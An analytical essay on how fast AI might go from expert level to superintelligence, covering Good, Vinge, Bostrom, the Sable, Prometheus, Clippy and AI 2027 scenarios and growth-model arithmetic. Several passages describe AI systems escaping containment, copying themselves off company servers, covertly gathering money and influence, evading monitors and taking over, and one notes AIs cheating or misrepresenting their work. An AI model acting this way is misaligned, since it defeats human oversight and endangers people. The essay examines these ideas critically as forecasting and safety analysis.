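# Could superintelligence arrive overnight? The arguments for a sudden arrival and the evidence

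## What "sudden" means, and where the idea comes from

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of forecasts from a research group called the AI Futures Project, defines it in nearly the same way. Takeoff usually means the transition from AI roughly as capable as human experts to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes hours to weeks, and a slow one takes years. Some writers on AI safety expect a fast takeoff, and a few describe it happening in a single night.

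How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from how soon it starts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at not far below one half. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. Someone who accepts this forecast could still expect the next stage to last ten years, and someone who thinks such AI is forty years off could expect that stage to take an afternoon.

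Much of the reasoning about speed depends on the difference between training a model and running it. In training, computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, using an enormous body of examples, until it performs well. A training run can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Running a copy of the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, takes far less work. Both use compute, the processing power that companies also need to test research ideas.

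On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes a calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson. Suppose that training a human-level model takes 10³² arithmetic operations over four months, or about 10²⁵ a second. If each running copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the company could use a tenth of the same machines to run 100 million copies as soon as training ends, so it would go from having no human-level AI researchers to having 100 million almost overnight.

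If those copies do AI research, they can help produce a better model, which then does the research better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and rapidly accelerating AI progress driven by it is called an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include loops in which humans still do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, because AI helps write the code for new AI systems, but it need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

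### Four claims in one word

People who say that superintelligence could arrive suddenly may mean any of four things. The takeoff may be short in calendar time. It may break from earlier trends, so that existing measurements give no warning. It may surprise outsiders because the work wasn't public. Or it may move faster than the people monitoring it can follow, either because it is quick or because there are too few of them. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

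A takeoff could be very short even if everybody saw it coming. Suppose a company announces in January that on 1 June its AI systems will start doing research to improve themselves. Its published test results have followed the same accelerating curve for years, and outside forecasters extend the curve and agree that superintelligence will follow in about three weeks. Regulators spend the spring installing a cut-off switch and staff it in shifts, and superintelligence arrives when the forecasters predicted.

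Davidson's forecast is somewhat like this. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, then another one to twelve months to superintelligence. Such a path can be smooth and still very steep. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

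A break from trend, or discontinuity, is different. It is a jump that puts a measure of progress well above what its earlier trend predicted. Suppose scores on a test of research skill rise two points a year for a decade. Then a graduate student publishes a new training method, and the next public model gains thirty points, which is fifteen years of progress at the old rate. The method then runs into trouble, and superintelligence takes another eight years of open work. The earlier scores didn't predict the jump, but the takeoff is still slow and governments have plenty of time. One possible cause of such a jump is an overhang, a stock of unused capability, hardware or technique that people could quickly put to use once someone found out how.

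If development is secret, superintelligence can arrive suddenly for the public but gradually for the people building it. A government laboratory might take two years to go from expert-level AI to superintelligence. Its staff would track the progress and see nothing surprising, while everyone else would learn of it at a press conference. The more ordinary commercial version starts with internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before, or without, releasing it. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that a good deal of automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it.

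The last claim compares the length of the takeoff with response time, which is the time from the start of an event until people have noticed it, understood it, decided what to do and done it. A takeoff that lasts four years, in public and exactly on trend, would still finish before a treaty that takes six years to negotiate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of change much faster than human institutions are suited to. Response can also fail for reasons unrelated to the takeoff's length. Suppose that during the same four-year takeoff a model copies itself off the company's servers at night, and nobody can reach the one engineer on call, who could have stopped it in ten minutes.

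The four claims tend to be true together, since a project that lasts a week is easier to keep secret than one that lasts a decade, and harder to respond to in time. But evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another. Proof that companies hide their best models, for example, would not show how long a takeoff would last. The remedies also differ. Reporting rules address secrecy and a night shift keeps staff on hand overnight, but neither slows the rise in AI capabilities.

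### What Good and Vinge said about speed

People have expected a quick transition for about as long as computers have existed. In 1951, Alan Turing said, without giving a timescale, that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012).

Most later writers start from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord points out that the argument assumes this step repeats, with the first machine designing a second,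 the second a third, and so on.

That passage contains no duration. Good came closest to giving one in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he imagined educating a machine of Newton's ability, teaching it how it was built and asking it for "a far more economical and larger machine". An "explosive development in science" would follow, with medicine and information retrieval making "giant strides every month". An endnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The monthly pace described scientific progress, and he gave no figure for how quickly the machine itself would improve. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might remain so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, an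 objection people still make.

The idea that the change could take only hours entered the discussion with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge wrote that the change might throw away all the old rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He noted that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening in a matter of hours, and he himself asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to go on. The main one was the rise of humankind, since people can work through many problems in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can. This analogy gives a reason to expect a large speed-up, but no reason to expect the change to take a day rather than a year,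 because it doesn't show how much work there is to speed up.

Vinge also mixed the different kinds of suddenness. His essay forecasts a long and very visible approach, in which machines take over higher and higher jobs, radical ideas become commonplace within months, and everyone eventually talks about the coming change. People would therefore expect the change, but the event that triggered it would probably still be unexpected to nearly everyone, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who would think they were only adjusting some parameters.

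Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a hard takeoff as one that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors", and a soft takeoff as one that takes years. One hundred hours is a little over four days. Anyone who uses "hard takeoff" in Vinge's sense is therefore claiming both that it would be fast and that it would come without obvious warning. The slides cite Bear's story "Blood Music" as an example of a hard takeoff, and two works of futurism and a novel as examples of a soft one.

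Vinge did not stick to the figure, either. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he describes one experiment in a research programme finally succeeding and transforming the world "in just a matter of hours". In the Roland Berger interview *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he says the hard takeoff lasts "just a few months (or a few hours!)", too fast in either case for human planning. A few months is several hundred times longer than a few hours. That difference matters a great deal to whether superintelligence could arrive overnight, but it hardly mattered to Vinge, who was mainly concerned with whether people could plan.

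### Bostrom's three takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these impressions into categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the durations as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom also described how people could respond in each case. In a slow takeoff, they can try policies in sequence and train new experts. In a moderate one, they can use existing institutions but hardly build new ones. In a fast one, only earlier preparation helps, and the outcome may be settled before anybody notices anything unusual.

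Many people now call a takeoff of several years slow, though Bostrom would have called it moderate. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from the book, extends a fast takeoff to "days or weeks".

Bostrom also supplied an argument, built on a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall as a system neared human level, because one missing insight might complete a nearly finished design, a machine that could read quickly might absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. Meanwhile, effort would rise, at first because success attracts money. After a point Bostrom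 called the crossover, the system's own work would drive most of its further improvement, so effort would grow along with ability and the next improvement would come faster.

The guide's writer set the argument out in ten steps but did not accept it. One objection is that the easy gains would be gone by the time they were needed, because a machine that can read fast will have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The history of language models supports this, since companies trained them on internet text from the start. The other objection is about the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback loop is negligible. For the loop to matter, a company's product has to do most of the company's work. Few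 products came close to that in 2014, and how close AI companies are now has to be measured.

The argument also gives no reason to expect superintelligence within a night rather than a year, even if every step is correct. In the guide's reconstruction, each stage takes "minutes to years", and so does the whole process.

### What remains of "overnight"

To say that superintelligence arrived overnight, we need to know when the process began and when it ended, and neither point is clear. In November 2026 Mowshowitz observed that recursive self-improvement is "not technically one singular moment" and has no fixed starting time such as "8:52am on a Tuesday". He still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans increasingly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner. He also lists several end points that people use, including the arrival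 of a system with some particular ability, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the moment when AI is visibly in charge.

Vinge had allowed for this in 2005, but only in soft takeoffs, where he thought people might dispute exactly when the takeoff began and ended. If careful observers cannot agree to within a month on when self-improvement began in earnest, they cannot know that it took six hours.

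A worked example in the *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much the label "sudden" depends on the starting point. An AI begins on 1 January with one breakthrough every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it about 10% faster. By 20 March it makes one a day, and late on the night of 29 March, one a second. Each gap is about a tenth shorter than the last, so even an endless series would take only ten times the first gap, or some ninety days. About two-thirds of the breakthroughs up to the one-a-second mark fall within the final twenty-four hours. One could fairly call this an overnight takeoff, or a three-month takeoff that anyone counting breakthroughs would have noticed by February. The example also assumes that the AI can make and test a breakthrough in a second. Ord treats the time each round of improvement takes as central to how explosive the growth can be.

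Even if the whole process takes much longer, single events within it can literally happen overnight. A training run can end, a manager can approve a deployment, or a model can escape the system that was supposed to contain it. So "overnight" may describe the steep last stretch of a longer acceleration, or it may describe one decisive event within it. In the second case, the length of the takeoff hardly matters compared with who was available to notice the event and respond.

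Two claims about the takeoff are worth testing. The strong claim is that AI passes from roughly the level of human experts to superintelligence within hours or days, as in Vinge's hundred hours and Bostrom's fast takeoff. The moderate claim is that this takes months, as in Davidson's one to twelve months. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take a similar position. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less", and they judge that preliminary evidence suggests it could happen. But they are describing a rate of progress, and whether a few years' worth would be enough to reach superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is.

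"Months or less" includes hours, so it is easy to read support for a takeoff of months as support for a takeoff of hours. A takeoff of months could include one or more three-month training runs, but a takeoff of hours would have to happen without them, because each run lasts about two hundred times as long as a ten-hour night.

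## Stories in which it happens overnight

Almost all accounts of AI becoming superintelligent in a single night or over a weekend come from stories. The best-known recent one takes up three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about an AI that its makers launch on a Friday morning. In a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, the decisive moment comes at three in the morning.

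The quiet building is part of the setting in these stories. None of the writers argues that superintelligence would arrive at night because fewer people are at work then, and none used a public holiday. A reader can test how much each plot depends on the quiet building by asking whether it would still work with everyone at their desks.

### Sable's sixteen hours

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic has just finished training a model named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable, unlike earlier models, has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, and reasons in vectors (strings of numbers) instead of words. To find out what it can do, the engineers run it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and give it hard mathematical problems, including proving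 the Riemann Hypothesis. Sable uses about 13,000 parallel lines of thought for the mathematics and the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. The next morning, the engineers are pleased with the results.

Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for the night's work, which the makers of a video retelling quote in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each GPU produces 100 vectors a second for sixteen hours, or 57,600 seconds:

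100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion vectors

Suppose a vector holds as much meaning as one English word. At 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, a person would think 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year, and would need about 14,300 years to think a trillion. The book rounds this to fourteen thousand. The full 1.152 trillion vectors would take about 16,400 years, or longer if a vector of 16,384 numbers holds more meaning than a word.

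The arithmetic is right, but it measures only how much thinking takes place. In one night each GPU produces 5.76 million vectors, which is thirty days of that person's thinking, or less than a year even if a vector were worth ten words. The sixteen thousand years are 200,000 separate months of thinking done at the same time. Two hundred thousand people who each spend a month on a problem generally won't get as far as one person who could spend sixteen thousand years on it, because many steps can't begin until the previous one is finished.

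A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a share *s* of a job has to run in sequence, then *N* processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With 200,000 processors and a sequential share of 1%, the factor is about 100, and most of the machines are idle for most of the night. The night then yields a hundred times thirty days, or roughly eight years, of one person's thought. If the share is 0.1%, it yields about eighty years. The share might be very small for trying thousands of unrelated approaches to a proof, but it would be larger for building one theory on top of another. The book gives no figure from which to calculate the share.

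Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this with the "parallel scaling law" that Galvanic's scientists observe in Sable. They write that the machines are "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than 200,000 people talking to each other. Sharing would help, because no machine would repeat another's work and all of them could start from the latest finding. But a machine still has to reach a finding before the others can use it. For one night to be worth thousands of years, extra machines would have to make the thinking deeper as well as broader, and Yudkowsky and Soares simply assume in the story that they do. AI in Context left the sharing out of the video, which has many separate copies of Sable, to keep the model closer to existing ones. AI in Context thinks that such a model could be dangerous too. That may be right, but at the book's speeds each separate copy would have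 about a month to think.

Sable doesn't become superintelligent that night, either. Galvanic trains it further on the results and releases it to corporate customers a few days later. In SuperSummary's chronology, copies of Sable then spend about two months quietly gathering money and influence, and after another three months they worry mainly about the development of rival AIs. A pandemic follows and lasts for years. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it then quickly becomes superintelligent. The story therefore describes a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

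The night matters in this plot because Sable can do a vast amount of useful thinking between one inspection and the next. A larger night shift would not have reduced that thinking. Staff watching the screens would have seen vectors, though they could have stopped the run if they had found something wrong. In a passage that a reader quotes in an online exchange with the book's critic Clara Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that more thorough monitoring tools might have led Galvanic to abort. In that case, they write, another company with fewer precautions "would charge ahead".

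They take up the same point on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they gave the company real precautions so that readers wouldn't attribute the outcome to cynicism about AI companies. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they nevertheless call its carelessness one of the weakest points in the story, and agree that a sufficiently paranoid company would shut Sable down immediately. But they expect that a shutdown would only postpone the disaster if people keep building smarter AIs without being able to make the AIs' goals match their own. This argument is about whether disaster comes eventually, and gives no reason to expect the decisive step to take one night.

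### What the story is for

In a note after the Sable story, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their only real prediction is the ending, in which humanity loses. They chose the plot because it was "plausible and easy to write", as they put it in *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They also wanted it to tie together the abstract arguments from the first part of the book, which "are what ultimately carry the case".

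The same web page sketches other ways the story could begin, including one with no breakthrough. AI improves slowly, people find workarounds for its misbehaviour, and things mostly go fine until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other". On that day, AIs acting together become able to cut humans out of the loop if they try. This change would have an exact date, but it could follow decades of gradual progress, and nothing visible would have to happen that day.

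In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked an especially slow scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the book could have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. They call this faster version "entirely plausible" but say they avoided it because the speed would have made the story feel less believable.

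To show that such leaps happen, they cite the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb, and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, a year after experts had said that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon. The bomb followed years of secret work, so it was much less sudden for the physicists who made it than for people who read about it in the newspaper. ChatGPT came after several years of published language models. Both were surprises, but neither technology went from ordinary to overwhelming overnight.

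Yudkowsky and Soares's better reason for expecting a jump is a guess about thresholds. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares two nuclear chain reactions that look nearly identical at the start. If every neutron leads to 0.98 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if every neutron leads to 1.02, it explodes. After a hundred rounds, 100 neutrons have become about 13 in the first case and over 700 in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is probably a similar boundary between current AI and AI that can develop its own technologies, though they say their argument doesn't need one. Even if the boundary exists, we can't infer from the comparison how long each round would take for AI, so we can't tell whether the jump would take a night or a decade.

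### Prometheus and Clippy

Tegmark's story, which Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, comes closer to a takeoff within days. A secretive group inside a large company, the Omega Team, has built an AI called Prometheus that is exceptionally good at one task, programming AI systems. The team launches it at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at this job but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign by ten, the fifth version is running by two in the afternoon, and that evening the team puts its successors to work earning money online. By Sunday night the team is watching an animated film that Prometheus has made.

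In this story, the whole Omega team stays in the building to watch the results come in. They chose a weekend so that they could work undisturbed, and told their families and friends that they were on a corporate retreat. They want to keep outsiders away because they believe that powerful governments would do almost anything to stop them or steal their code. A visit from a single government inspector might have ended the project within hours.

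The other premise is that a new version takes about an hour. Four redesigns in five hours leave no time for the months-long training runs of today's companies, and Tegmark doesn't explain how each version learns so quickly. The story slows down a great deal once Prometheus has to deal with the outside world. Customers take about eight hours to pay, so the team's money doubles every eight hours, until the supply of suitable online tasks limits its income to about a million dollars a day. The team's media company needs three months to reach a hundred million a day. New hardware arrives only as fast as human engineers can learn to build it. Even on Sunday morning, Prometheus has a rather narrow range of abilities. Leonardo Impett's *Prometheus Wired* describes the book as inviting readers to weigh the plausibility of an "Asimov-esque tale".

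Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), labeled a "fictional short story", tries to imagine a hard takeoff using only known techniques. A researcher starts a routine experiment and leaves for the bars of San Francisco. The run is too small for the company to have to report it, so it doesn't need the month's notice and ethics board approval that a larger run would. At 3 a.m., with no one watching the logs, the model suddenly masters a set of tasks in a new way and comes to understand that it is an agent in a world. It later identifies with Clippy, an evil AI it has read about, and copies itself to a computer outside the company.

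But Branwen adds that watching would not have helped. The graphs average over so many tasks that the breakthrough appears as "merely a little bump", smaller than the usual noise. The escape, however, leaves behind an oddly long episode with a score of zero, which an auditor would have found surprising, "had they existed". The plot would therefore still work if a researcher watched all night, though it might not if an auditor came in at nine the next morning and could stop the model from spreading.

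Later in the story, on a Monday, a well-staffed national laboratory fails to act in time. The huge, carefully supervised AI it runs works out what is happening and tells its overseers to push the red button. The middle managers on duty have the authority to check for a false alarm but not to push the button, so they start the whole slow analysis again, and the laboratory is destroyed before they finish.

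Branwen's story also has a figure like Sable's fourteen thousand years. Once Clippy has spread to a billion devices, it gains up to 114,077 years of experience an hour, added up across all the machines. The machines then need several hours to exchange what they have learned from each batch, so each round of learning draws on hundreds of thousands of years of experience. About a week after the escape, Clippy's successor matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. That is very fast, but slower than Vinge's hundred hours, and it depends on a lucky discovery in a small model. The fictional researchers had expected such a discovery only from models at least a hundred times larger.

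A reader's sequel to the Sable story, posted online, makes more direct use of the weekend. A rival company hears about Galvanic's experiment, panics about its next round of funding and starts its own 48-hour run on 180,000 GPUs at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The AI does its planning over the weekend, but the delay it exploits comes after the staff return on Monday. They celebrate and then spend a full day arguing about what to ask it next, and none of them suspects anything.

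### *AI 2027* and the critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month, with no single night that decides the outcome. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, threw the result away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

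In *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until, in early 2027, they substantially speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, so the takeoff lasts somewhat over half a year. The American government starts paying attention before the takeoff begins. People keep working throughout, but they matter less as the company OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs under "a shrinking number of increasingly sidelined humans", in the words of a forum summary of *AI 2027*. Their presence doesn't save anyone in the ending where the company keeps racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a more hopeful ending, in which development slows down.

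*AI 2027* happens to describe a workforce of nearly the same size and speed as Sable. According to Knowt's *AI 2027* record, in March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer at thirty times human speed. Sable has 200,000 GPUs, each of which thinks thirty times as fast as the book's imaginary person. OpenBrain's overall progress speeds up only fourfold, because the company doesn't have enough compute to keep up with its programmers' ideas. At that rate, a sixteen-hour night brings less than three days of ordinary progress. The cases aren't quite alike, since Sable is working on mathematics and its own thinking, while OpenBrain's copies need to run experiments. But the comparison shows that one can conclude little from the number of machines and their speed without knowing what limits the work.

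Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, made parallel scaling his main complaint about the Sable story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he calls it a "deus ex machina", an invention that shifts the plot from many AIs improving over years to one AI that turns dangerous at a specific moment. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a discovery is likely, they should have defended that view at length, because it is where they really disagree with more moderate writers. If they don't think it is likely, he sees no reason to include it except to tilt the story in their favour.

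Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that a fast takeoff plays a major part in the story but gets only two sentences in the book's introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier later withdrew her most extreme wording but kept her central point, that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with abilities no earlier model had. A defender of the book replied that only the degree was new, since Sable combines three engineering advances and real models have also gained several large improvements between generations. The defender granted that reality would probably be somewhat smoother, and put the story at around the 80th percentile of weirdness given current trends.

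This reply makes a jump between two models more believable, because companies do combine new techniques in a single training run. It doesn't do the same for the sixteen hours, because it concerns what the engineers had put into Sable before that night. It also leaves open how much warning people would have. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* argues that the path to superintelligence will probably offer a number of opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them.

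The AI safety researcher Max Harms offers a different defense of the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately gave Sable little ability to improve itself, and kept it well short of vast superintelligence until humanity had already lost, to show that their argument works without a rapid intelligence explosion. If Harms is right, Yudkowsky and Soares did not intend Sable's night as evidence that superintelligence could arrive overnight.

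## Whether self-improving AI could make the leap in hours

The case that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in hours needs four premises: AI can do AI research, better AI does it better, the gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding more, and no step in the process is slow, as a long training run or a real-world test would be. The first three premises would make progress accelerate, but progress can accelerate for years before it becomes very fast. Whether the leap could happen overnight therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

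The first premise is already partly true. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds. They still sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see this progress as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. This disagreement hardly matters to whether a takeoff could happen in hours, because a loop that has to wait for people to think, sleep and hold meetings can't repeat many times in a night. The argument is about a later stage, when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues think we should take seriously the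 possibility that this stage will arrive within a few years.

In the second premise, "better" can mean smarter, faster or able to run on less compute, and the last of these alone would matter a great deal. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that a company with 30 million AI workers would have 300 million if it learned to run each one on a tenth of the compute. He added that such numbers may overstate the workforce, because the first AI that can do all the research may have to run a thousand times to match one second of an expert's work. In his example, the company's training computers could run the model 40 million times a second, which would equal the work of 40,000 people, compared with the hundreds then working on the leading models at AI companies. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

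### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky defended a takeoff of hours or weeks long before he wrote about Sable, including in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that all earlier progress had been driven by something roughly constant. Evolution produced human brains, and brains produced technology, but the technology never redesigned the brains. If an AI improved itself, each gain would improve the system that produces the gains. He argued that such a loop would either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Moderate, steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

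Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence could speed up the economy enormously, but Hanson doubted that a single project could go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world within days. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools, and asked whether investors should believe its promise to outgrow everyone else. The nearest real case was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, which developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s and deliberately used its own inventions to invent more. Engelbart was years ahead of the industry, but his laboratory never outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought that progress usually comes from many separate improvements, which many groups find and copy from one another.

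Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had sped up only a small part of the work, because the researchers still had the same brains. This explains well why Engelbart's loop was weak, and the same limit wouldn't apply to AI that did all the research. But it doesn't address Hanson's other point, that if superintelligence takes thousands of separate improvements, someone or something has to find and test each one, which takes time even when the researchers are very clever.

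Yudkowsky later put the question in terms closer to Hanson's. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. We could learn from the answer whether progress would explode, but not how long that would take. The same is true of the comparison to chain reactions in his later book.

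### Gains against rising difficulty

Davidson used a simple example to show what the third premise requires. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the ideas in them make it possible to run two copies of the researcher on the same computers. The next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers are now working on it, so they finish in two months. If it had taken eight, they would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed. Davidson calls the first case "Foom" and the second "Fizzle". New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last.

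Ord gives the general version, which comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a company gets from each unit of compute. Then

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is the return to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is 0.5, they get only about 1.4 times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

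Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is simply the company's compute multiplied by A. Suppose that the company gets no new hardware. We can then combine everything that stays constant into one number, c, and divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time, and if β is larger, they get longer.

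The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes three months.

| λ | β | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 months | 4 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 months | 4 days |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 15½ months | 19 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 years | 14 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the software takes more than half of the ten months to become four times as efficient. Anyone measuring it would see the second doubling take about nine weeks, the third six and a half, and the fourth less than five. The last doubling takes only four days, but it follows nine months of visible acceleration. In the final twelve hours, the software improves by only about a tenth. Even if ideas never got harder to find, ten doublings would take six months.

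To fit the same ten doublings into twelve hours, the first would have to take about 3.6 hours and the last less than ten minutes. The exponents determine how quickly the doublings shorten, but the total time is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. Davidson cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the efficiency of training algorithms had grown by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, or one doubling about every nine months. A first doubling in 3.6 hours would be about 1,800 times as fast. A takeoff in hours would therefore need a huge jump in speed when AI took over the research, as well as favourable returns afterwards.

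The model also gives some support to the view that the end would be very fast. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the sixteenth doubling takes about twelve hours. The seven doublings after the tenth take less than nine days and bring the total gain to about 130,000-fold. Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite shortly afterwards, a little over ten months from the start. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation must stop describing reality at some point, but if that point comes late enough, a year of acceleration could end with enormous overnight gains.

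Greater efficiency also may not lead to superintelligence. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no smarter than before. This understates the possible progress in one way, because the AI could also work on becoming smarter. But a company might gain vast amounts of efficient labour and still not know how to train AI in fields where nobody can quickly score the answers. We don't know how many doublings lie between expert-level AI and superintelligence. Davidson compares four orders of magnitude, or about thirteen doublings, to the step from GPT-2 to something close to GPT-4.

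### What the data say about returns

Whether λ is larger than β has to be measured. In 2023 Davidson cited Epoch's work on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms between 2014 and 2016 seemed to take slightly less than twice as much effort as doubling it between 2012 and 2014. That puts the field barely on the "Foom" side, but Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and might not carry over to general AI.

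Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's newer analysis of three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of the returns to research effort lie between 1.2 and 1.9. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. If the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that the finding depends on limited data and simplified assumptions.

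These numbers are easy to misread because writers define the returns differently. Ord uses 1 + λ − β, while many economists use the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ and β are equal, but otherwise they generally differ. The second and third rows of the table both have a ratio of 2, yet one takeoff lasts more than 50% longer than the other. So even if we knew the ratio very precisely, we couldn't work out from it alone how long a takeoff would last.

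In the simple model, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time it takes to become infinite, whatever the values of the exponents λ and β. If reaching the tenfold pace takes eighteen months, a hundredfold pace follows less than two months later. Someone who accepts the eighteen months therefore needs a reason other than the exponents to dismiss a very fast ending, such as a step that can't get any shorter.

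Ord also shows that we can't determine how the process will end from measurements taken partway through. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Those numbers fit a curve that eventually goes vertical, but they also fit one that keeps getting steeper and never does.

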